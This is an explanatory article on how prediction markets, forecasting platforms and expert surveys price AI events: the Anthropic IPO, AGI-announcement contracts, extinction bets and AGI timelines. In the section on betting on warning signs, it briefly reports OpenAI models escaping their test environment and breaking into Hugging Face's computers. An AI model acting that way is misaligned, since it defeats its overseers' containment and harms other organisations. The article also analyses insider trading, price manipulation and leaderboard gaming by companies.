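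Polymarket also ran a much bigger contract, with clearer rules, on Anthropic's market value at the end of its first trading day. According to a copy of the rules on the data site Struct, the value is the number of outstanding shares multiplied by the closing price, as shown on the exchange's official listing page, and a value on the boundary between two brackets counts toward the higher one. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports a value of about $1.27 trillion, so under these rules the $1.25–1.50 trillion bracket won.

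The odds on that bracket improved as the listing approached. In June, when people had traded only about $40,000, *Anthropic IPO Closing Market Cap* showed it at 24%. Trading had reached about $3 million by late October, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*. Shortly before the shares opened on 19 November, trading had passed $13 million and the winning bracket was the favourite at 51%, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investment site.

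The two contracts count shares differently. A value of $1.5 trillion needs a share price of only $83 on the fully diluted count, but about $114 on issued shares. This difference can explain why the favourite was $1.50–1.75 trillion in one contract and $1.25–1.50 trillion in the other, even if traders had not become gloomier in November. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%*, also attributes the fall in the $1.5 trillion odds on the day of the listing to the share count. The odds fell even though Anthropic had just sold its shares for more than it first planned.

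Contracts on the share price itself avoid this confusion, but traders gave lower odds to the outcomes that occurred. Just before trading began, they gave a 15% chance to an opening price of $110–120 and 22% to a close of $90–100, and both happened. Only $50,000 to $85,000 had gone into each of those markets, but their odds agreed with the bigger market's. If we spread the probability evenly within each price bracket and scale the total to 100%, they imply a 52% chance of a close between $95 and $114, the range that corresponds to $1.25–1.50 trillion. So the small markets were probably no worse than the big one, but traders in them had to predict the price within a narrower range.

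### People who know the answer

Employees of an AI company often know when its next model will come out, and some may bet on it. In late 2025 a Polymarket account made about $1 million by betting on who would top Google's list of the year's most popular searches. The account had earlier won about $150,000 on the release of Google's Gemini 3 model, and other traders suspected that its owner had inside information. In February 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets.

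Insider trading can make odds more accurate. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a release happens this week costs 30 cents, and an employee who knows that the release is on Thursday buys 10,000 contracts. Her orders push the price up to 80 cents, and she pays 55 cents on average. The odds are now 80% instead of 30%, so the squared error of the forecast drops from 0.49 to 0.04. But her $4,500 profit comes from the people who sold to her, who had no way to find out what she knew.

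If traders expect to trade against insiders, they may ask for better prices or stop trading, which makes the odds less accurate even on questions where nobody has inside information. They also have less reason to do careful research if an AI company's employee can always beat them. An employee who can influence a release date might delay a launch to win a bet.

Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, used 41.6 million trades on Kalshi to measure how far trades move prices. Informed trading moved prices more in "single-name" markets than in broad ones. Many AI contracts are probably single-name, since they concern one company's plans. Yet the gap between buying and selling prices was only slightly wider in single-name markets, and market makers, who earn money by constantly offering to buy and sell, made twice as much per contract there. They covered their losses to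 insiders with money from ordinary traders, who bought too much "Yes" in markets that mostly settled "No".

Insiders don't always trade early enough for the odds to be useful to others. The odds on GPT-5's release rose only in the last four days, so for most of the time the contract was traded, they were no better than a well-informed guess.

### Fake trades and pushed prices

In wash trading, people trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look busy, perhaps to attract customers or earn rewards for activity. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for signs of it by measuring how concentrated each account's trading was among its partners. Their index adds up the squares of each partner's share of the account's trading. An account that always trades with one partner scores 1, and one that trades equally with ten scores 0.1. About 18% of accounts scored 0.5 or more, but they made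 only 3.9% of purchases by value.

The index is a rough guide because it can flag innocent accounts and miss wash trading. A newcomer who has made a single trade scores 1, while ten accounts that trade evenly among themselves each score about 0.11 and go undetected. Wash trading doesn't necessarily distort the price, but it makes trading volume a less reliable sign that many people have checked the price.

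A trader can also move a price deliberately. Suppose contracts are worth 30 cents each and a manipulator buys 10,000 of them at an average of 50 cents, pushing the displayed chance up to 70%. The expected loss is $2,000, a small advertising expense for a start-up that wants headlines about its new model. In a busy market, other traders would quickly sell at 70 cents and bring the price down, but in a market with only $50,000 of total trading, the false price could last long enough for a journalist to quote it.

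Traders can also try to manipulate how a contract settles. When traders dispute a result on Polymarket, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it, and those with more tokens get more votes. In March 2025, a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States that month paid "Yes" although the two governments had signed nothing. One holder had reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Honest disagreement can be just as disruptive. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace. A contract on whether a company has "achieved AGI" would leave far more room for dispute.

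AI companies can influence the ranking that settles contracts on the best model. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation in Arena, and it ranked second. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. A company can also test several versions privately and publish only the best score. If ten equally good versions have random errors of about 10 points each, the highest will score about 15 points too high on average, which can be enough to take first place when the leaders are close. Traders who foresee this will include it in the price, so the odds will predict the ranking more accurately but be less reliable evidence of who has the best model.

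### When AI programs place the bets

More and more traders use language models to read news, estimate probabilities and place orders, but it is hard to say how much of the trading this accounts for. On Polymarket, crypto contracts made up 67% of purchases but only 25% of the money, with an average purchase of about $15 compared with $123 in politics. Frequent small trades suggest automation, but simple programs without AI can produce the same pattern.

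AI programs could make the odds on neglected questions more accurate, because they can check hundreds of small markets that no person would find worth the time. They can also react within seconds when a ranking changes or a company publishes a new model. But many of these programs run on the same few language models and read the same articles. If one misreads a contract's rules, others may make the same mistake, and their combined orders would then make the price look much better supported than it is.

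## Can people usefully bet on AGI or on an AI catastrophe?

People can already bet on AGI, but the best-known contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket pay out if OpenAI announces that it has AGI, whether or not the claim is true. Few people trade them, and prices for distant deadlines can stay wrong for years because correcting them often earns less than a government bond. Human extinction is even harder to bet on, since a winner could never collect. Some designs avoid this problem, but their odds mostly reflect something other than the chance of extinction.

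### Paying on an announcement

Kalshi shows its contract to customers as "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?" The American regulator's record, CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), lists it more accurately as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" According to the rules in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a copy of the contract on a trading app, "Yes" pays if OpenAI announces AGI by the deadline, and OpenAI is the source that decides. The app's prices, which are undated, imply a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

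Polymarket's version pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces by the end of 2026 that the company has created AGI. It cost 12 cents in early June 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026). ClearMarket, which grades the clarity of contract rules, gave the contract a C. The rules allow both official statements and "a consensus of credible reporting" as evidence, but don't cover a conflict between them.

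Neither set of rules defines AGI, so people with opposite views of AI can agree on the price. Someone who is sure that OpenAI already has AGI and someone who thinks AGI is decades away might both see a 12% chance that OpenAI will announce it by the deadline. The second person would be allowing for an announcement made for publicity.

OpenAI's reasons to announce AGI can also change while its models stay the same. Under an earlier agreement, its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would have ended once it was judged to have reached AGI. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* explains that in April 2026 the companies agreed to continue the payments through 2030 regardless of technical progress. That removed a large financial reason to claim AGI, so the odds of an announcement should have fallen even if nobody's view of the technology had changed.

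### Did OpenAI announce AGI in September 2026?

OpenAI came close to announcing AGI on 3 September, when it released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it.

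Bettors holding "Yes" could have argued that a company's president is an official representative and that he had said AGI was here, while those holding "No" could have replied that he gave a personal opinion and avoided a formal declaration when asked for one. The "No" argument seems better, and there seems to have been no formal dispute. Four days later, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) was still covering what bettors expected OpenAI to announce before 2027, so the briefing had apparently not settled the contract. Polymarket lets only approved users propose a result for this contract, which makes it harder for a bettor to start a dispute.

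The Benzinga headline refers to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who declared after Astra's release that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). His opinion could not settle a contract about OpenAI. He had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, replying to an interviewer who defined it as AI able to start and run a technology company worth over $1 billion. Huang pointed out that this definition didn't require the company to last (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*).

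Exchanges could settle bets with a test instead of relying on announcements, but they would have to specify how to run it. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, with software that managed its memory in a way OpenAI had designed. It scored 62.7% with the neutral software that the test's organisers use to compare models, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Whether a contract with a 90% threshold paid out would therefore have depended on which software was used. The organisers also say that a perfect score would not prove a model is AGI.

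### Very little money at stake

By 11 June 2026, people had traded only about $78,000 on Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce before 2027 that it had achieved AGI (Struct, *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027*). The latest 25 entries in its trading record covered six days and totaled about $276, and two accounts made 14 of them. On the previous year's contract, which had the same rule, 1,000 people traded $358,000 (Struct, *openai announces it has achieved agi in 2025*).

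Bettors put far more money on questions that settle soon. By late October, they had traded $6 million on when Anthropic would list its shares, according to The Korea Times. Bets on the release of one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million, according to The Information.

Trading volume also overstates how much is at stake, because the same contract can change hands many times. Open interest, the number of contracts that people still hold, is a better measure. For example, Kalshi has a contract on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before his death or August 2099, whichever comes first. By April 2026, people had traded about 116,000 of these contracts but still held only about 40,000, according to Hugging Face's *kalshi scraper*, a dataset of Kalshi prices.

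Thin trading can produce prices that contradict each other. In April 2026, the last price on Kalshi for AGI "before July 2027" was 39 cents, while "before October 2027" was 38 cents. Anything that happens before July also happens before October, so the October price should be at least as high. Both prices are above Solflare's 26% for "before 2028", which presumably dates from another time.

A trader may not be able to profit from these prices, because they come from past trades and she would have to pay what sellers ask now. At the past prices, "Yes" for October at 38 cents and "No" for July at 61 cents would cost 99 cents together. At least one of the two would always pay $1, and both would pay if the announcement came between the deadlines. But if sellers ask 40 cents for the October "Yes" and 63 cents for the July "No", the pair costs $1.03 and she could lose 3 cents. The Mars contract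 had a 3-cent gap between its buying and selling prices that month, and a gap that size on each AGI contract would be enough to wipe out the 1-cent profit.

The two last prices therefore don't necessarily mean that any trader overlooked the order of the July and October dates. They also show that a difference of a cent or two between thinly traded contracts is meaningless.

### Why distant prices stay wrong

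Suppose a "Yes" contract that settles in three years costs 10 cents, but the true chance is 2%. A trader who knows this can buy "No" for 90 cents and will get back 98 cents on average. That is a gain of 8.9% over three years, or

(0.98 ÷ 0.90)^(1/3) − 1 = 2.9% a year.

If a safe government bond pays 4%, she would do better to buy the bond. She will leave the error alone until "Yes" costs more than about 13 cents, so a few enthusiasts can keep the price far above 2 cents. The limit rises quickly with the wait:

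| Years until settlement | Highest "Yes" price not worth correcting, if the true chance is 2% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 cents |
| 3 | 13 cents |
| 5 | 19 cents |
| 10 | 34 cents |

She could profit sooner by selling early if the price fell, but she would need other traders to correct the price.

Kalshi reduces this problem by paying interest on open positions, as Polymarket does on a few. If the exchange paid 3% a year on her stake in the three-year contract, her return on "No" at 90 cents would rise from 2.9% to about 5.7%, more than the bond's 4%. She would then bet against any "Yes" price above about 5 cents. If the exchange also paid 4%, she would bet against any "Yes" price above about 2 cents.

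Interest helps less when traders have better uses for their money. Someone who expects to earn 8% a year from shares would still ignore a "Yes" price of up to about 14 cents, even with 4% interest from the exchange. She also has to trust the exchange to stay in business and keep paying that rate. In the Mars contract, "No" cost 90 cents, so a buyer could gain at most 10 cents, or about 0.35% a year over 30 years before interest, even if Musk has no chance of going.

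Lionel Page and Robert Clemen's *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013) used a large set of trades to test whether prices are less accurate when settlement is further away. Prices were reasonably well calibrated close to settlement, but further ahead they showed the favourite-longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes are overpriced and likely ones underpriced. Only traders who did not need a high return on their money could profit from these errors, as we would expect if the errors were caused by the cost of tying up money until settlement.

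A low price on AGI by a distant date is therefore probably too high, and a high one probably too low.

### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky found a way to bet on human extinction by having the optimist pay at the start. Caplan, the optimist, gave Yudkowsky $100. If unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human survival) has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

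The bet works like a 13-year loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% a year after inflation, except that he never has to repay it if AI kills everyone. If a dollar in 2030 were worth as much to both men as a dollar in 2017, the break-even chance of extinction would be 50%, because Yudkowsky would then repay, on average, the $100 he received. The bet favors Yudkowsky if the chance is higher than that and Caplan if it is lower.

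Most people prefer to have money sooner, which lowers the break-even chance. If a bettor values money r less for each year of delay, it is

1 − (1 + r)¹³ ÷ 2.

| Preference for money now (r) | Break-even chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0% a year | 50% |
| 2% a year | 35% |
| 4% a year | 17% |
| 5.5% a year | About 0% |

Yudkowsky's acceptance could therefore mean that he thought extinction by 2030 was more likely than not, or only that he had good uses for $100 in 2017.

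Taking the bet is even weaker evidence of Caplan's beliefs if he would otherwise have saved the money until 2030. He can collect from Yudkowsky in any future where he is alive to spend his savings. If 5.5% after inflation beats his other investments, he could sensibly accept even if he thought extinction was likely. Yudkowsky benefits only if he spends or gives away the money before the world ends.

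Caplan also takes the risk that Yudkowsky will be unable or unwilling to pay. If he thinks there is a 20% chance of this, he expects $160 instead of $200 if the world survives. Assuming he has no preference for getting money earlier, the chance of the world ending at which he breaks even then falls from 50% to 37.5%. Yudkowsky's terms might also appeal to someone who is short of cash and not worried about AI, because 5.5% above inflation is a low rate for an unsecured loan. Yudkowsky joked that he wanted Caplan's perfect betting record on the side of human survival, and with only $100 at stake, both men may have cared more about making a public point than about the money.

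Larger bets would give people more reason to think carefully, but the lender would want security. If Yudkowsky had to lock up $200 until 2030 to get the $100, he would have less to spend before then, and the bet would be pointless for him. Exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket have the same problem, because they make traders deposit enough to cover their possible losses. A house would be better security, since the borrower can live in it while it backs the loan. But a pessimist with a house can already get a long fixed-rate mortgage from a bank, and the interest rate doesn't reveal the bank's view of AI.

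### Betting on warning signs

People can also bet on events that might come before a catastrophe and would leave them alive to collect. For example, a contract could pay if an AI system causes $10 billion of damage by 2028, or if one escapes from its test environment and breaks into another company's computers. The second contract would have paid in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

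These contracts can settle within a few years, which also reduces the cost of waiting. The difficulty is in getting from the warning sign to the catastrophe. Suppose the $10 billion contract costs 24 cents. A pessimist might put extinction at 10% and expect such damage beforehand in 60% of the futures that end in extinction and 20% of the others. This gives

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 24%.

An optimist who puts the chance of extinction at 1% would agree with that price if she expected the damage in about 23.6% of the futures where humanity survives. The two disagree tenfold about the risk of extinction but have no reason to bet against each other at that price.

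Warning signs can also make people more careful, so a sign that alarms traders may help prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests after deciding that the model might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. A contract on reaching that level would have paid out, but the extra tests may have made an accident less likely.

### Conditional markets

Conditional markets are meant to show which policies would help prevent a catastrophe. A market of this kind has two contracts. One pays if there is a major AI accident and Congress has passed a safety law, and the other pays if there is an accident and Congress has not. If a contract's condition about the law isn't met, the exchange cancels the trades and returns the money. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that governments should choose policies by comparing prices like these.

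The trouble is that the prices measure correlation, and a policy decision needs cause and effect. Suppose traders think AI is equally likely to look dangerous or safe over the next few years, and that a law would cut the risk of an accident by a third in either case:

| How AI looks | Chance Congress passes the law | Accident risk without the law | Accident risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80% | 30% | 20% |
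| Safe | 20% | 3% | 2% |

If Congress passes the law, AI probably looked dangerous, so the accident risk is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 16%. If it doesn't, AI probably looked safe, and the risk is about 8%. The contracts would trade at 16 cents with the law and 8 cents without it. Traders would be pricing both contracts correctly, but a careless reader would conclude that the law doubles the risk.

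Choosing the policy at random would solve this. If a coin toss decided whether the law passed, the prices would be 11 cents with the law and 16.5 cents without it, and the difference would correctly show the law's benefit. No legislature will decide an AI law this way. But an AI company could randomly choose which of its minor model updates get an extra round of safety tests, and let people bet on how many faults customers find in each group. That market could be useful, though it would address a much smaller question than most people have in mind.

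Conditional markets also attract less trading, because many bets tie up money for months and are then refunded. They don't make it easier to collect winnings after human extinction, either.

### Play money and markets without an answer

On Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, nobody gives up bond interest by betting on a distant event. That makes it easier to run markets on questions such as whether AGI will arrive before 2036, which The Information reported had odds of about 50% there. Traders still have a limited supply of play money, and those who want to climb the rankings will prefer bets that settle soon. Manifold has at times lent users some of the play money tied up in their positions, which makes long-term bets more attractive, as interest does on Kalshi.

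Play money doesn't solve the problem of betting on extinction. If anyone is alive to see an extinction market on Manifold settle, it settles as "No". A trader who wants to score well should therefore buy "No" whatever she believes, and the price of "Yes" will be too low unless enough people buy it to make a point.

A self-resolving market tries to get around this by paying people without waiting for the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) describe one in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*:

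1. Forecasters give their probabilities one after another, and each can see the earlier answers.
2. After each answer, there is some chance that the market closes.
3. When it closes, most forecasters earn more the closer their answers were to the last one.

The last forecaster has seen all the earlier answers and has some information of her own, so her forecast is used in place of the true outcome. Suppose you think the chance of extinction is 10%. If you expected the next person's information to raise or lower that figure, you would already have changed your estimate. Your best guess of what a better-informed and honest person will say later is therefore also 10%, so your best strategy is to report what you think.

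This depends on forecasters expecting each other to be honest. If you believe the chance is 10% but expect everyone after you to say 1% because that is the respectable answer, you will earn more by saying 1% too. The others may be thinking the same about you. In an ordinary market, someone who bets against the crowd can make money if the event happens, but here she would only lose it.

Some evidence suggests that a related method works. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger and colleagues rewarded some forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts, and others for accuracy on questions with known answers. The two groups were about equally accurate. But good information was available on those questions, and honest effort was the easiest way to guess what other careful people would say. On AI extinction, forecasters might find it easier to guess a familiar number. If they all misjudge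 the danger in the same direction, the last forecaster will too, and the market will reward them for the error.

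## Do odds, forecasting platforms and expert surveys agree about AI?

The newest forecasts for AGI, or for something close to it, range from 2027 to 2098, mostly because the questions are worded to describe events of very different difficulty. Individual experts disagree widely even when they answer the same question, but as groups, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) give similar answers. We can rarely compare surveys with markets on AI's effects, because no market pays out on the outcomes that worry people most.

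### The newest dates

The forecasting platform Metaculus has an easier and a harder question on AGI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI dates. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports its latest results.

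| Source | When asked | Who answered | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Undated | Traders | OpenAI announces AGI | 44% before 2030 |
| Polymarket | June 2026 | Traders | OpenAI announces AGI | 12% by the end of 2026 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | 2026 | About 1,800 volunteers | One system passes a set of tests | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) |
| Metaculus, "first general AI" | 2026 | About 1,900 volunteers | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
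| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Invited experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical work | 2050 (2039 to 2065), if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Invited superforecasters | Same as above | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, "all tasks" | December 2024 | Part of a sample of 1,580 researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042, if nothing seriously disrupts science |
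| AI Impacts, "all occupations" | December 2024 | Part of the same sample | Machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

Forecasters see a 50% chance of the event by each single date, and 25% and 75% chances by the two dates in brackets. The Metaculus medians are uncertain by a year or two, because another copy of its question list from 2026 gives August 2028 and October 2032 instead.

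### Announcements, tests and professionals

The betting contracts set the lowest technical bar, because they pay out if OpenAI merely announces AGI. The announcement still might not come first, since OpenAI may have commercial reasons to keep quiet and a rival's breakthrough wouldn't count. Kalshi's odds rise by 18 percentage points between the 2028 and 2030 deadlines, and at that pace they would pass 50% in the second half of 2030. This is close to Metaculus's date for the first general AI, but only by coincidence, because a company could announce AGI without passing Metaculus's tests, or pass them without announcing anything.

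Each Metaculus question requires a single system to pass all of its tests. For the easier question, the system must pass tests of conversation, reading and school mathematics, and learn an old Atari game. The harder one, according to Longterm Wiki, requires passing a Turing test (in which judges try to tell the system from a person) and a test of robotic skill, and scoring high on exam questions and programming problems. A system could do all this and still lack the independence to replace an employee.

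LEAP's definition is much closer to replacing people. The AI must be on sale and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. An AI that could replace almost every lawyer, accountant and editor, but not a good air traffic controller, would fall short. (A footnote to the results gives a different standard, top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, so the exact bar is a little unclear.)

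The LEAP question also asks when more than half of the panel will agree that such an AI exists. A panelist who expects the AI in 2045 but thinks it will take five more years for most of the panel to agree should answer 2050.

The 2050 date is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is about 0.80 × 50% = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5%. This is halfway between the conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the date around 2057. The result is approximate because the medians of two separate questions may not fit together exactly.

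Much of the gap between Metaculus's 2030 and LEAP's 2050 is probably there because the two forecasts are for different events, not because LEAP's experts are sceptics and Metaculus's volunteers are enthusiasts. The median LEAP expert expects that by 2030 AI will succeed at 80% of the software tasks in METR's benchmark that take a human expert eight hours. So the experts expect AI to handle a full day's programming fairly reliably about 20 years before it meets their definition of AGI.

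### All tasks or all occupations?

The AI Impacts survey shows how much wording alone can matter. It asks some researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions tell respondents to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone adopts it. Since a job consists of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the researchers' date for all occupations is 56 years later. The survey assigns questions at random, which rules out one group happening to be more optimistic.

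The gap was even wider in the 2023 survey, at about 70 years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they don't know why, but suggest several possibilities:

- Only the tasks question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Before the occupations question, respondents estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that they think will be among the last to go.
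- Some people may include physical work when they think about jobs but not when they think about tasks.
- Some may give a date for adoption despite the instructions.

The physical-work explanation looks weak. When respondents named a job that would be among the last, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56).

Part of the gap could come from confusing when AI will be able to do jobs with when it will actually be doing them. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and then only a 50% chance that it will be doing even half of those jobs within another ten years. But a delay of about ten years is much shorter than the 56-year gap.

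The order of the questions may matter more. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may give a later date for automating all jobs. AI Impacts could test this by asking some researchers about all jobs first.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) pools the answers to both questions from the earlier surveys and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That 55-year range summarizes what researchers believe more fairly than either median date.

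### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event. It asks the others for the probability that the event will happen by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

Asking researchers for a year or for a probability should, in principle, give the same forecast. In 2023, however, those who filled in years gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks by 2040, while those who filled in probabilities put that date at 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they gave each equal weight and published 2047.

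Suppose a researcher, asked when the chance will reach 50%, would say in 20 years. If she were asked instead for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years, she might cautiously answer 10%, 30% and 70%. A line through those answers reaches 50% at about 35 years.

AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each researcher's three answers and then averages the curves. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, which neither of them believes. The published date, like a market price, may therefore not match any individual's opinion.

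### Who answers?

Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, and people who already expect AI to matter have more reason to spend time on questions about it. The audience at a Harvard event shows how unusual a self-selected group's views can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before the event, the typical audience member put the chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly bad at 40–60%. The median AI researcher said 5% on a nearly identical question in 2023. Small changes in wording and two years of AI progress could explain part of the difference, but probably not a tenfold gap.

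AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by inviting every author it can reach from six leading venues. It offers them money and doesn't mention risk in the invitation. AI Impacts reports in its *FAQ* that researchers who had given little thought to the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median risk of 5%, so people already worried about AI did not produce that result.

The expert survey's response rate was low, at 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. People who studied as undergraduates in Asia expected machines to master all tasks 11 years earlier than others did. They were less likely to respond in 2023, so a complete sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. These researchers know the most about the next models, but they have a financial interest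 in sounding optimistic.

The date of a survey matters too. The AI Impacts forecast moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one, but respondents to the latest survey answered in December 2024, before the models of 2025 and 2026 were released. A Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in early October 2026 gives a rough idea of newer opinion. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years.

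About two thirds of those researchers expected AGI by 2031. But the poll defined AGI as doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than anyone. The sample is also too small to show that researchers as a whole have moved their forecasts a decade earlier.

### Why did Metaculus dates stop getting earlier?

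| When | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Around the start of 2025 | October 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| 2026 | September 2027 or August 2028 | November 2030 or October 2032 |

The first row comes from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The second comes from an old copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and from Longterm Wiki, and its dates are approximate.

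Metaculus forecasters brought both dates much closer after the release of ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and finds that all five shortened their estimates. But by 2026 the Metaculus date for weakly general AI had moved 11 to 22 months later, while AI systems kept improving. In spring 2026 the length of software task that the best AI on METR's chart could complete 80% of the time doubled within three weeks, from about 1.5 hours to 3.1.

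Part of the slippage is arithmetic, because a forecast can move later without the forecaster becoming any more pessimistic about AI. Suppose that at the end of 2024 a forecaster gives a 25% chance each to the event happening in 2025, in 2026, in 2027 and after 2027. Her median is the end of 2026. If 2025 passes without the event, each remaining period has a one-in-three chance, and her median moves six months later, to the middle of 2027.

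The forecasts also depend on the rules of the questions. One system must pass every test, so the date depends on its weakest skill, and better exam scores don't help a system that can't pass the robotics test. Someone also has to run all the tests and publish the result. AI companies have little commercial reason to do that for an old Atari game, so the forecast is partly about whether anyone will run the tests.

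Finally, forecasters had already expected a lot of progress, so a rise in benchmark scores should bring forward the dates they forecast only if it is faster than they expected.

### What do people expect AI to do?

LEAP panelists rate AI's importance in 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. A "technology of the century", such as electricity, is level 8. Agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. In spring 2026, experts gave level 8 the highest probability, 35%. Both experts and superforecasters had moved towards the higher levels since nine months earlier.

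| Outcome | Survey forecast | Nearest market price |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches level 9 or 10 by 2040 | 35% (LEAP experts), 31.5% (superforecasters) | Long-term real interest rates |
| Generative AI assists with work in 2030 | 18% of American work hours (LEAP experts), 10% (public) | Shares in companies whose jobs are exposed to AI |
| An AI-related catastrophe within five years | More than 10% for each of 18 separate risks | None with matching terms |
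| Human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power | Median 10%, mean 18% (AI researchers) | None |

Bond yields do not clearly contradict the LEAP forecasts. Experts give level 10 on Silver's scale an 11% chance, and in the earlier bond example a 10% chance of explosive growth or extinction added only about 0.35 percentage points to a 30-year yield. If level 9 also meant growth of 30% a year, the combined 35% chance of levels 9 and 10 would add more than a percentage point, which would be harder to reconcile with today's real rates. But the scale ranks social importance and doesn't specify a growth rate. Electricity, for example, changed almost every industry without bringing growth anywhere near 30% a year.

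**Employment.** An accountant who uses AI for an hour a day counts towards the 18% of work hours whether her job is secure or about to disappear. Share prices can also rise in both cases, so they don't show whether AI will eliminate jobs. A contract on the unemployment rate would be a more direct signal, but it would also pay out in an ordinary recession. There seems to be no liquid market in jobs lost specifically to AI.

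The five-year figure for catastrophe comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They assumed business as usual and counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The financial threshold is only about 0.3% of American GDP, so these forecasts cover outcomes far milder than extinction.

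Even so, the estimates together imply a high risk of disaster. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower. Still, either these experts think a disaster on this scale is fairly likely by 2030, or people give inflated answers when they rate risks one at a time.

The extinction figures are rough too. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely human extinction or permanent loss of power was at any time, and asked others about only the next hundred years. Both groups gave a median of 5%. Researchers may expect nearly all of the danger to fall within those hundred years, or they may have picked a small round number without thinking much about the period. In the 2024 survey, the median for the open-ended question rose to 10%, and across the three versions of the question,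 26% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance.

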